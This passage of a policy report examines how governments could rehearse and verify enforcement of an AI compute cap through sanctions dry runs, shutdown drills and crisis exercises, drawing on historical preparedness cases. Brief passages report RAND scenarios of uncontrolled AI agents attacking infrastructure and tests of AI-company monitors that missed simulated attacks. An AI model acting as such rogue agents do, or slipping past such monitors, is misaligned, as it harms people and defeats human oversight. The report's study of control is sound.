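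Officials would therefore want each entry to give the company's name, registration number, owners and known aliases, the sites and chips it controls, a contact who can be reached at night, the exact measure to apply, and the law that permits it. Aliases matter because violators use front companies. The Swiss list, for example, describes one Iranian company, Sabalan, as a cover name for another.

Such a list would quickly go out of date. Suppose 2% of entries become wrong each month because a company is sold, renamed or changes supplier. On a list of 200, about 43 would be wrong after a year and 77 after two. The rate is invented, and it would be far too low for customers who rent chips by the hour. Governments could reduce the problem by linking entries to the chip register that a moratorium needs anyway, so that the order applies to whoever is operating a given site when it takes effect.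 Somebody would still have to check a sample every month and delete outdated entries.

### A timed dry run

Officials can test how banks and customs would handle a prepared sanctions list without sanctioning anyone. In one precedent for involving financial specialists, FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise with the Taiwan Academy of Banking and Finance on economic and cyber pressure against Taiwan. A dry run of the sanctions list would be more practical than a tabletop exercise.

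Suppose banks agree to open 60 dummy accounts in the names of invented companies, some under slightly different spellings or behind a parent company. The finance ministry then sends the banks a sanctions list that includes these companies, at an hour known only to the organisers, ideally on a Friday evening. Evaluators record when each bank receives the list, when it blocks each account, and how many real customers it would have blocked by mistake. If the banks catch all 60, the organisers can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, provided the dummy accounts are as hard to find as real ones and the banks' mistakes are independent.

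Customs officers would receive the same list and look for a marked shipment of chips whose paperwork names a freight company instead of the buyer. The organisers should also measure how long it takes to correct errors. If a bank takes three weeks to release an account it froze by mistake, ministers will soon hesitate to use the system, even if the bank can freeze the right account in an hour.

A dry run with invented names cannot show whether the real list is up to date. To check that, a small team with security clearance would have to sample real entries and confirm that each company exists, still owns the listed assets and still uses the named bank. The dry run would also leave out the violator's attempts to evade sanctions, so it would help to add a war game in which one team tries to move money and chips before the sanctions take effect.

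### Triggers, secrecy and cost

An automatic trigger makes a response more certain, because no government has to be willing to act first, but it also responds to false alarms. If inspectors check 100 large data centres every week and one check in a thousand wrongly indicates a violation, they will raise about five false alarms a year. Five mistaken asset freezes a year would probably destroy support for the agreement. The automatic penalty should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a few days' suspension of computing services and chip deliveries. Ministers could decide on asset freezes and longer bans after a formal finding.

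Snapback lies between the two, since one government starts the process and the penalties then take effect unless the Council agrees to stop them. The Europeans used the 30 days to bargain, and a period of that length could be worth keeping for slow violations, such as failing to declare a store of chips. A large training run leaves no time for bargaining, so the suspension would have to take effect first and lapse unless governments confirmed it, much like a 72-hour shutdown order.

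It is harder to decide whether to publish the list. A penalty can deter only those who know about it, but a company that finds its bank accounts on a published list can empty them. The freezing of Russia's reserves, for example, apparently surprised Putin, according to Singh. A measure he did not expect cannot have done much to deter him. If the allies had announced it in December, the threat might have carried more weight, but Russia could have moved some of the money.

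Governments could publish the kinds of target, the penalties and the trigger, but keep names and account numbers secret. Some leaks are likely because every ally that helps apply the list needs to see at least part of it. A long countdown also gives targets time to act. After snapback, the EU exempted contracts signed before 30 September 2025 if they were consistent with the deal and the restored rules, according to *Iran Regime* by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. This is fair to businesses that acted lawfully, but a similar exemption under a moratorium could encourage a rush of chip orders during the countdown. Chips are harder to hide than money, and if a suspected violator started shipping them out of a registered data centre, inspectors could treat this as a reason to act sooner.

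States that impose sanctions also bear some of the cost, as Iklé warned and as Europe's hesitation over SWIFT showed. In a moratorium, the country that makes the chips would lose sales, and the country that hosts the data centres would lose rent and perhaps face retaliation. Governments can estimate these losses beforehand and agree to share them, for instance through a fund that compensates suppliers who cut off a customer. If a government refuses to contribute while the losses are still hypothetical, its partners should not count on it to give up contracts after a violation.

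## Exercising the response to a breach of a compute cap

Organisers can test lawyers with a mock hearing and banks with a dry run. But to find out whether ministers, lawyers, banks and data-centre staff could stop an illegal training run together, they would have to take all of these groups through the same simulated violation. No published exercise seems to have done this for a compute cap, but officials have played through many other AI crises since 2025, and they tended to run into the same difficulties.

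### What AI crisis games have rehearsed

RAND, an American research institute, runs the largest series of exercises. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations of disruption caused by advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the deliberately light format. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. They respond to a crisis, then learn of a later development that usually makes it worse, and respond again. Notetakers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they lacked and what plans they wished somebody had written. Nobody grades the players, because the aim is to find out what a government should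 prepare.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In all four runs, the players' response depended on who they thought had carried out the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, and to get China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI. Because they could hardly do both, they looked for "no-regret" actions that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and asked which systems it could switch off individually.

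Attribution was also difficult in seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, protest, foreign influence and hacking were hard to tell apart, and players struggled to attribute the campaign and choose a response quickly enough for it to be useful. An illegal training run should be easier to trace because it needs a building, a power supply and usually a customer account, though a front company renting chips from abroad would make tracing somewhat harder.

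RAND also ran 26 games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios that ranged from a surprise cyberattack to energy politics on the Korean peninsula. Another 17 games took place in Europe or used European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The public summaries of both sets describe the games' design but contain little detail about what the players did.

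The most useful results for a moratorium come from three tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how fifteen to twenty senior officials in each country played the role of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to govern it and damaging a strategic asset the state had paid for. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

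None of these published accounts describes players enforcing a halt on training, although RAND may have tried it in a game it has not written up. An older series, Intelligence Rising, concentrates on the race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 of its games and stress the importance of international cooperation and the difficulty of aligning corporate interests with national ones. AI companies hold exercises too, but those Axios reported in October 2026 were about surviving a political revolt after an AI disaster. In that report, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable.

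### One alarm, five exercises

An exercise programme for a compute cap could begin with a scenario in which a data centre has 10,000 H100s and permission to run existing models for customers. Its power use normally rises and falls with demand, but for 45 hours it has stayed close to the maximum, as it would during a training run. If the chips are working at 40% of their rated capacity, a training run would have used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and would pass the cap of 10^24 in another 24 hours. At 50%, it would have used 8.1 × 10^23 and would pass the cap in ten and a half hours. Officials can't tell from a power meter which rate is correct, so they have to plan to respond within ten hours.

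All five exercises would use this case. The ministers' decision in the tabletop would become the lawyers' instructions, and officials would later serve the lawyers' order on a real operator.

Ministers, or the deputies who would stand in for them at night, take part in a two-hour tabletop exercise. At first they know only the power readings and the operator's explanation that a customer is running a climate model. Then they learn that the customer is a front for a company in which their own government has invested. The European exercises suggest that the discussion will stall at this point, so the organisers should not make the exercise easier by choosing a foreign enemy as the violator.

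The ministers have to settle who decides, how much evidence is enough, and what officials should do in the meantime. Interim steps might include those that would be justified even if there turned out to be no breach, such as preserving the logs, blocking large transfers of data out of the building and sending inspectors. The ministers should also leave the exercise with a written trigger, for example "two independent indicators and no adequate explanation from the operator within an hour." *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that governments define the trigger conditions for crisis decisions in advance, subject to democratic accountability.

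In the legal drill, lawyers have two hours to turn the ministers' decision into an order that somebody can sign. The organisers can build in traps. For instance, Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away from a training facility. An order to remove the saved weights would conflict with that rule, so the lawyers would have to provide for sealing the copies on site or find another legal power to remove them.

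In the sanctions dry run, the finance ministry names the invented customer and its parent company on a list that goes to cloud companies as well as banks. A customer who loses one cluster may rent another, so an hour after the list goes out, an evaluator tries to open a cloud account in the parent company's name.

In a live shutdown exercise, an operator agrees to lend 1,000 chips for half a day while they run a lawful training job. At $3 per chip-hour, this costs about $36,000. Officials serve the shutdown order, and the operator actually stops the job instead of only walking through the steps. Training software often saves a copy of the weights during a normal shutdown, which in a real breach would preserve what the government is trying to contain. The order has to specify whether the operator may save a copy.

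Inspectors then check whether the job has stopped. They would have to rely on power meters, network traffic and a physical inspection, because on-chip metering and hardware enforcement do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In some trials, the organisers should instruct the operator to cheat by restarting the job in another building or copying the weights to an outside server. Inspectors fail these trials if they confirm that the job has stopped, however quickly the first cluster was shut down.

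If chips with built-in enforcement mechanisms become available, the exercise can test those too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or having chips deactivate themselves at a FLOP cap. Either would be much faster than sending an inspector, but a live test would have to show that the mechanism disables the right chips and that the lawful owner can switch them on again.

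In the no-notice test, the organisers rent 1,000 H100s through an ordinary customer account and run a harmless job for six hours. The job multiplies random numbers so that its power use and network traffic resemble those of training, but it produces no model. It uses about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval. The monitors on duty should notice the job, find out who is running it and reach someone who can stop it. The organisers end the test before any minister announces a finding or any bank freezes an account.

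Someone could still mistake the test for a real breach. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American air-defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article recommends labels that stay attached to exercise information and permissions that expire. A visible label would give away a no-notice test, so a few officials could instead hold a sealed description of it and answer queries before anyone takes a step that is hard to undo. Any order issued during the test would lapse after a few hours.

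The series should also change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point", the FLOP threshold at which a policy stops working because too many actors can get enough computing power to break the rules. Organisers could look for that point by repeating the alarm with smaller clusters and a lower cap. They could also split the run evenly between four data centres in three countries, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may learn to combine small clusters for large runs. An order naming one building would then stop only a quarter of the computing.

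### Innocent alarms and pass marks

If every alarm in an exercise is a real violation, the players' best strategy is to shut everything down at once. They may lean that way anyway because, according to War on the Rocks, wargames give players a strong bias toward action that does not match real behaviour. The organisers should therefore include innocent alarms and not say how many. For example, a job described as a climate model might really be one, a meter might be faulty, or two lawful jobs might look like one illegal run.

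Mistakes on innocent alarms matter more than exercise scores suggest, because most alarms outside exercises will probably be innocent. Suppose there are 50 innocent alarms for each violation, and officials judge 95% of both kinds correctly. For each violation, they would stop an average of 0.95 violators and 2.5 innocent operators, so nearly three-quarters of their shutdowns would be wrong. In an exercise where half the alarms were violations, only 5% of the same team's shutdowns would be wrong.

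Organisers need to set targets before the exercise starts. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes a security researcher who complains that companies without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The targets below are one possible set for the ten-hour scenario, and no treaty or regulator has adopted them.

| Measure | If the alarm is a violation | If the alarm is innocent |
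|---|---|---|
| Time | The chips stop within 10 hours of the alarm | Officials clear the operator and lift any pause within 10 hours |
| Attribution | Officials correctly name the operator, the customer and whoever controls the customer | Officials name nobody as a violator |
| Lawful action | Every order rests on a power in force, has the right signature and affects only the chips it names | The same applies to any temporary pause |
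| Cessation | Within 24 hours, two independent measurements show that the job has stopped everywhere, and inspectors have accounted for the saved copies | The lawful job restarts from its last saved copy |

A team would have to meet all four marks in the same trial. Averaging them would let a team that shut down the wrong company pass if it acted very quickly.

Responding faster makes it harder to avoid acting on innocent alarms, so a government has to choose openly between the marks for each. OpenAI has already made such a choice for its own AI agents. When its monitoring system flags dangerous behaviour, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A similar default for data centres would make the ten-hour mark much easier to meet, because the chips would already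 be idle while officials investigated. It would also interrupt more lawful work, but a pause does little harm if officials lift it promptly.

### How much a clean record proves

A government that passes ten exercises out of ten will be tempted to announce that its response works. The record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the response really failed 26% of the time, it would still pass ten independent trials in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05. Ten clean exercises therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record is

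1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean exercises in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bringing the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate down to 5% takes 59 exercises with no failures, or 93 if one fails. Exercises that simulate violations and those that simulate innocent alarms need separate counts. If ten exercises are split evenly between the two, there are only five of each, and five clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

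The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the response stays the same throughout, but neither is quite true. Each repair after an exercise changes the response being tested, so strictly speaking the count starts again. That is no reason to avoid repairs, but a government cannot combine passes from before and after a major reorganisation in a single count.

Repeating a single scenario is also much less informative than varying it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks through ten trials each. The monitors never caught half of the attacks, and caught only eight every time. Ten trials of a single attack could therefore have shown ten successes or ten failures, depending on which attack was chosen. Similarly, a government that rehearsed the same 10,000-chip alarm ten times would learn little about how it would handle a training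 run spread across three countries.

No government is going to assemble its cabinet 59 times. Small samples with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because resources are limited, as War on the Rocks acknowledges, and ministers' time is among the scarcest resources. Less demanding steps can be tested more often. Officials could call a randomly chosen data centre every week and have 59 results in just over a year. They could also serve practice orders monthly, hold live shutdowns every quarter and involve ministers only in one or two full exercises a year. This schedule would give good evidence about telephone numbers and signatures, fair evidence about shutdowns, and very little about the political decision. Testing the steps separately would miss failures that arise only when they run together, so occasional full exercises would still be necessary.

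### ControlAI's five-minute shutdown

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for procedures that would let companies and governments quickly shut down dangerous AI systems, along with regular "fire drills". It suggests fully shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. It compares these drills to the hourly test messages that operators send to keep the hotline between Washington and Moscow ready.

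Stopping AI services for ten minutes a year would cause little direct loss of service, but some customers would need hours to restart systems that depend on AI. Hospitals or emergency services might need exemptions. Cutting the power to many large data centres at once could disturb the electricity grid, so operators would probably have to stop the services and leave the machines idling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that switching everything off would be very costly, because AI may be creating a great deal of economic value or contributing to critical services. It favours methods that stop large training runs and let permitted work continue.

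The drill would show whether orders can reach every company at the same time and whether each can stop serving its users. It would also reveal which users cannot cope without AI for five minutes. This is worth knowing before a crisis, because a minister who fears that a shutdown will close hospitals is likely to hesitate to order one.

As a test of a compute cap, though, the drill has a serious gap, because a company could pass by no longer answering customers while its chips kept training. Companies could also easily prepare for it if they knew the date. At two drills a year, 59 clean results would take almost thirty years. Successes at different companies on the same day would add only some evidence, because the companies would share the same instructions and warning.

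An exercise that paused only training runs would be cheaper and more useful. The authority would pause one large run at a time, without announcing the dates in advance. Five idle minutes on 10,000 H100s cost about $2,500, and an hour to restart the run would bring the total to about $32,500. Inspectors could check the power meters during the pause, and customers using finished models would notice nothing. Because a real emergency might involve several companies, the simultaneous shutdown would still be worth trying, perhaps every few years and with plenty of warning for hospitals.

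### What rival states could practise together

The United States and China already have a plausible place to start, because in September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents". By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

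A joint exercise could begin by sending a test message and timing the reply, which would reveal almost nothing sensitive. Both sides would learn whether anybody answers at night, whether the translation is accurate, and whether the person who answers can reach someone with authority. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games wanted a back channel to China set up before a crisis for much the same reason, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before one occurs.

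The American and Chinese armed forces offer a modest precedent. Their officers met in May and November 2026 to review how both sides were applying their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Reviewing procedures is less demanding than holding an exercise, but it shows that rivals can regularly discuss each other's conduct without settling their larger disputes.

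A joint tabletop would be harder, because the first sign of a violation may come from a spy or an intercepted message. The organisers can keep such sources out of the exercise by using an invented country and giving both teams only what treaty monitors would share, such as power readings, chip records and inspectors' notes. They could then add an accusation without a source. The accusing team cannot explain how it knows, so it asks for an inspection of a particular building and must rely on what the inspectors find. The exercise would test whether the treaty's procedures can turn a secret tip into evidence that both sides accept.

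Each country could also hold a live shutdown of a cluster whose operator has agreed, and invite the other country's inspectors to confirm the shutdown. The cluster should contain no sensitive work, and the inspectors would bring meters that both sides had examined beforehand. They would see how a shutdown is done but would not need to see the host's own monitoring system.

Countries would do better to practise some parts of the response alone. A joint sanctions exercise using real names would reveal to each side which of its companies the other planned to target. Response times are also sensitive. If China learned that the United States needed nine hours to authorise a shutdown, it would know how large a cluster it needed to finish a training run before then. The countries could share only whether they met an agreed deadline, although a rival's report of a pass may not be very convincing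 without further detail.

A joint exercise held at an hour convenient for both Washington and Beijing would avoid one of the main difficulties it ought to test. Beijing is 13 hours ahead in winter, so an alarm at 2 p.m. on a Friday in Washington arrives at 3 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Even allies had difficulty coordinating across time zones in a NATO exercise described by FDD (2026), which participants joined from Poland and from their home countries. Ministries in that exercise often worked "beside each other but not with each other".

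## Whether success in an exercise predicts success in a real violation

Governments deciding whether to allow training again would want to use exercise results to forecast how well enforcement would work in a real violation. Predictive validity is the extent to which results on a test forecast results in the situation the test represents. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses.

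To show that enforcement exercises predict performance in a real violation, researchers would need to compare many governments' exercise results with their results in later violations, using the same measure for both, such as hours from alarm to shutdown. Nobody can do this for a compute cap, because no government has enforced one. The nearest evidence comes from emergency services, weapons sites, war games and public health.

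A pass is informative only if unready governments would probably fail. Suppose half of all governments are ready and a ready government passes an exercise 95% of the time. The table shows how informative one result is, depending on how often unready governments pass.

| Unready governments that pass | Chance that a government is ready after a pass | Chance that it is ready after a failure |
|---|---|---|
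| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

Passing an easy exercise is only weak evidence that a government is ready for a real violation, though failing one is still evidence that it isn't. Repeating the exercise may not help. If unready governments pass because the exercise leaves out the hard part of enforcement, they will pass every time, and even 59 passes without a failure would not show that a government is ready.

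### What reviews of emergency exercises measured

Researchers have rarely compared exercises with real emergencies. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) screened 5,488 articles for *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* and found 20 studies that met their criteria. They sorted the outcomes into four levels: participants' reactions, what people or organisations learned, how responders behaved in a real incident, and what happened to the casualties. Fifteen studies assessed learning and seven assessed reactions. Only one assessed behaviour and casualties. It examined the response to a shooting at a Colorado school six months after a full-scale exercise. One incident cannot show whether the responders would have done worse without the exercise.

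An earlier review of 86 studies of health emergency exercises of all kinds, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), found that participants gained knowledge and confidence, but that it "is not clear" whether these gains last or improve a real response. Confidence without better performance could do harm, since a confident minister may see less need to fix weaknesses. In 2025, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues) still called the effect on real performance "an underdeveloped area of research".

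*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* accepts exercise results as a proxy for real performance only if the exercise represents a real incident well. The paper therefore reviews 90 after-action reports on an influenza pandemic and three hurricanes for common difficulties that organisers could build into scenarios. A moratorium would start without any such reports, so exercise organisers would have to borrow difficulties from related cases, such as the unread email about the Medicare breach.

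### Two verdicts from Manchester

The Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people, is unusually informative because local services had recently rehearsed similar attacks. Two months earlier, health staff had taken part in a tabletop exercise and a practical one, whose scenario included a suicide bombing at Manchester airport. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing, and interviewed 21. Those who had attended an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and many said it helped that the exercise was recent.

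Skryabina, Betts and their colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that training improved the response. That seems too strong, because the survey measured what volunteers thought of their own performance. Those who attended the tabletop exercise were also mainly commanders, who may have felt better prepared anyway.

Problems in the police and fire service's response to the bombing had also appeared in an exercise a year earlier. In May 2016 both services took part in Winchester Accord, which simulated a terrorist attack on a Manchester shopping centre. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, and they took more than two hours to arrive after the real bombing. The police inspector coordinating the force's initial response was overwhelmed in the exercise, and the inspector in that role in 2017 was also overburdened, according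 to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*. In 2022 the chief constable of Greater Manchester Police accepted that the force had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises.

Winchester Accord therefore predicted the real failures quite accurately. ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry* reports that many of the night's other failures had also occurred before, in exercises or real emergencies. This evidence partly reflects hindsight, because an inquiry into a disaster looks for missed warnings, and nobody has counted the exercises whose alarming results were not followed by a real failure. But a fault found in an exercise is likely to recur if nobody fixes it.

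### Good results at Y-12

The evidence on successful exercises is less encouraging. Y-12, a complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for American nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site manager became suspicious. The US Department of Energy sent inspectors. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the guards had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

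The manager noticed the problem because he had a forecast to compare with the outcome. Organisers of compute-cap exercises could make the same comparison by having evaluators write down beforehand the times and failures they expect. The organisers should investigate a surprisingly good result as carefully as a bad one.

Current and former guards told the inspectors that cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, swapped in the best guards, and kept six or seven extra ones armed and on standby. They also said some guards put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, to disable them. The inspectors believed these accounts but found no documents to support them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it. The security contractor also helped plan the tests of its own guards.

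Nine years later Y-12 faced real intruders. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences, defaced the outside of the uranium store and beat on its wall with a hammer. They did not get inside. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how the guards responded:

- One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
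- Another used a movable camera that actually showed the intruders, but failed to notice them.
- Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol vehicle to take a phone call and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. Staff tested some equipment by checking only that it sent a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders immediately.

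Since at least 2010, official reports had described the site's security as working well, based largely on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012 a separate DOE assessment found a high probability that the systems would detect intruders. The alarms did go off, as the assessment predicted, but it had covered only the alarms and not whether the guards would respond. Iklé worried about a similar gap between detection and response in arms control.

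There is no evidence that cheating on tests caused the 2012 failure, but tests were still being leaked. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a written test for the guards, complete with answers, in a patrol car the night before they were due to take it. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that the inspectors had sent the test to the contractor for comment because federal officials at many sites knew too little about guard work to check the questions. A guard officer then emailed it to colleagues, warning that it would "not be a good idea for these to be left lying around". The guards denied any intention to cheat, but the inspector general doubted them, and the inspectors rewrote the test.

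### Restarting a lost game

Millennium Challenge, a large American war game held in the summer of 2002, went wrong in a different way. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the "Red" enemy against the "Blue" team, which represented the United States. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that Blue could not intercept them. According to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, he then attacked 16 Blue warships with cruise missiles and small boats, and sank the fleet in a day.

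The organisers refloated the ships and continued. General Peter Pace argued that leaving Blue's forces dead would have wasted another 13 days of experiments. This is reasonable, and Van Riper himself had expected a reset. But the organisers then restricted Red, for example by ordering it to switch on anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them. The command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

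An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times says the military later presented the Millennium Challenge war game as a vindication of its plans for high-tech warfare. The organisers had a stake in that conclusion. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) quotes a briefing from shortly before play began, in which the general in charge called the game "the key to military transformation".

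The unrestricted part of the game showed one way to defeat a fleet. The scripted part could still test equipment and procedures, but it could not show that Blue would beat an enemy free to choose its own tactics. The same distinction could apply to a game about enforcing a compute cap. If the team playing the violator copies the model weights abroad on the first evening, organisers may restart play to let the finance ministry practise sanctions. They should still record the enforcers' loss, and not count a later win under restricted rules as a pass.

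Free play can also produce useful surprises. In *Observations*, a Red commander recounts hiding some of his plans from the person playing Red's political leadership, and later learning that this person had been hiding intentions from him. In a real violation, a government might likewise sincerely but wrongly deny that its laboratory was training a forbidden model.

### A ranking before the pandemic

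In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. According to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, by June 2020 the United States was among the countries worst hit by COVID-19, while Jamaica and Fiji, which ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated it. The index scores countries on published information rather than on exercises, but it shows that an assessment of capacity can fail to predict performance.

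*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two assessments of countries' health preparedness. The two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect), but their correlations with COVID-19 mortality up to July 2020 were only 0.31 and 0.37. Agreement between assessors is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because both may be counting the same laboratories and written plans.

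Peter Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with COVID-19 death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, as one would expect of a useful index. Perhaps early deaths depended mainly on where the virus arrived first, and capacity mattered more once vaccines were available. Within the United States, Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, found mostly no association between states' preparedness scores and their death rates in 2020.

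The index may therefore have had some value for a long emergency, but a training run does not last into a second year, when slower strengths could begin to matter. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats the index's 2021 edition as a measure of baseline capacity, separate from how a response changes over time. Such a measure does not show whether leaders will use the capacity they have.

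### Plans that reassure

Some preparations may be meant more to reassure people than to work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and recovering from nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations write them when others expect them to control a danger they have little experience with. The plans make the danger look manageable by comparing it to something familiar, for example by treating a nuclear evacuation as a larger version of an ordinary one. Their main function is to persuade regulators and the public that somebody is in charge, though many planners believe their own plans.

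A plan to stop an illegal training run would meet most of Clarke's conditions. No government has stopped one, the public would want reassurance, and companies waiting to resume training would welcome written assurance that everything was ready. Planners would also naturally borrow from something familiar, such as closing an unsafe factory, although a factory, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied to another country overnight.

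Some such plans may still be useful even if Clarke is right, since a plan that has never faced a real event can contain the correct telephone numbers. But exercises can serve the same purpose as the documents, particularly if officials choose the scenario, invite the press and announce success the same day. An exercise is more likely to be serious if it could have embarrassed its sponsor and if somebody later fixed the problems it found.

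### Covert tests and what followed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run tests of this kind on the licensing of radioactive materials that could be used in a dirty bomb. In an investigation published in 2007, its staff invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence. The commission issued one in 28 days without visiting the company. GAO staff then altered the licence to permit larger purchases, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. The state of Maryland did better, telling a second fake company that inspectors would visit before any licence was issued, and GAO withdrew the application.

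The commission tightened its checks so that staff would normally visit or meet unfamiliar applicants. GAO tried again with three fake companies in an investigation published in 2016. Two failed to get a licence. The third got one although its rented premises were empty, then used the licence and an altered copy to get two suppliers to accept orders. The combined orders would have been a more dangerous quantity than either alone. In a test published in 2022, investigators bought material with forged licences instead of applying for real ones. GAO recommended that sellers confirm licences for these smaller quantities with the regulator, as they already had to do for larger ones.

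These tests probably predict real performance better than most exercises, because the officials and suppliers did not know they were being tested and performed exactly the task that a criminal's application would have required. Only the applicant's intention was artificial. The sequence of tests also shows how much one repair achieved, since site visits blocked some fake companies but did not stop forged paperwork. Organisers of a no-notice chip rental exercise could likewise try a different front company after each repair.

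Covert tests work best at the early steps, such as checking customers or noticing an alarm. GAO could secretly test whether a clerk would issue a licence, because that is the clerk's normal work, but not whether a president would impose sanctions on an ally.

### What a minister would do

An exercise can show that a minister knows which order to sign, has the power to sign it, and can do so at 3 a.m. But signing in an exercise has no real consequences, so success doesn't show that the minister would sign the order against an ally, a rival with nuclear weapons, or a company that employs thousands of voters. Evidence from real cases is also selective. For example, the US government acted quickly against Anthropic's Fable 5, but it was already in a dispute with the company, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would treat a company it favours.

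Automatic triggers reduce the number of decisions that need political courage, but officials may still have to decide whether the triggering event has happened. US law requires the government to cut off certain aid to a country after a military coup removes its elected leader. When the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration decided that the law did not oblige it to determine whether a coup had taken place. It made no finding, so the cut-off did not apply. A trigger for a compute cap would need a default for cases where nobody makes a finding, like OpenAI's rule that flagged activity stops unless somebody clears it in time.

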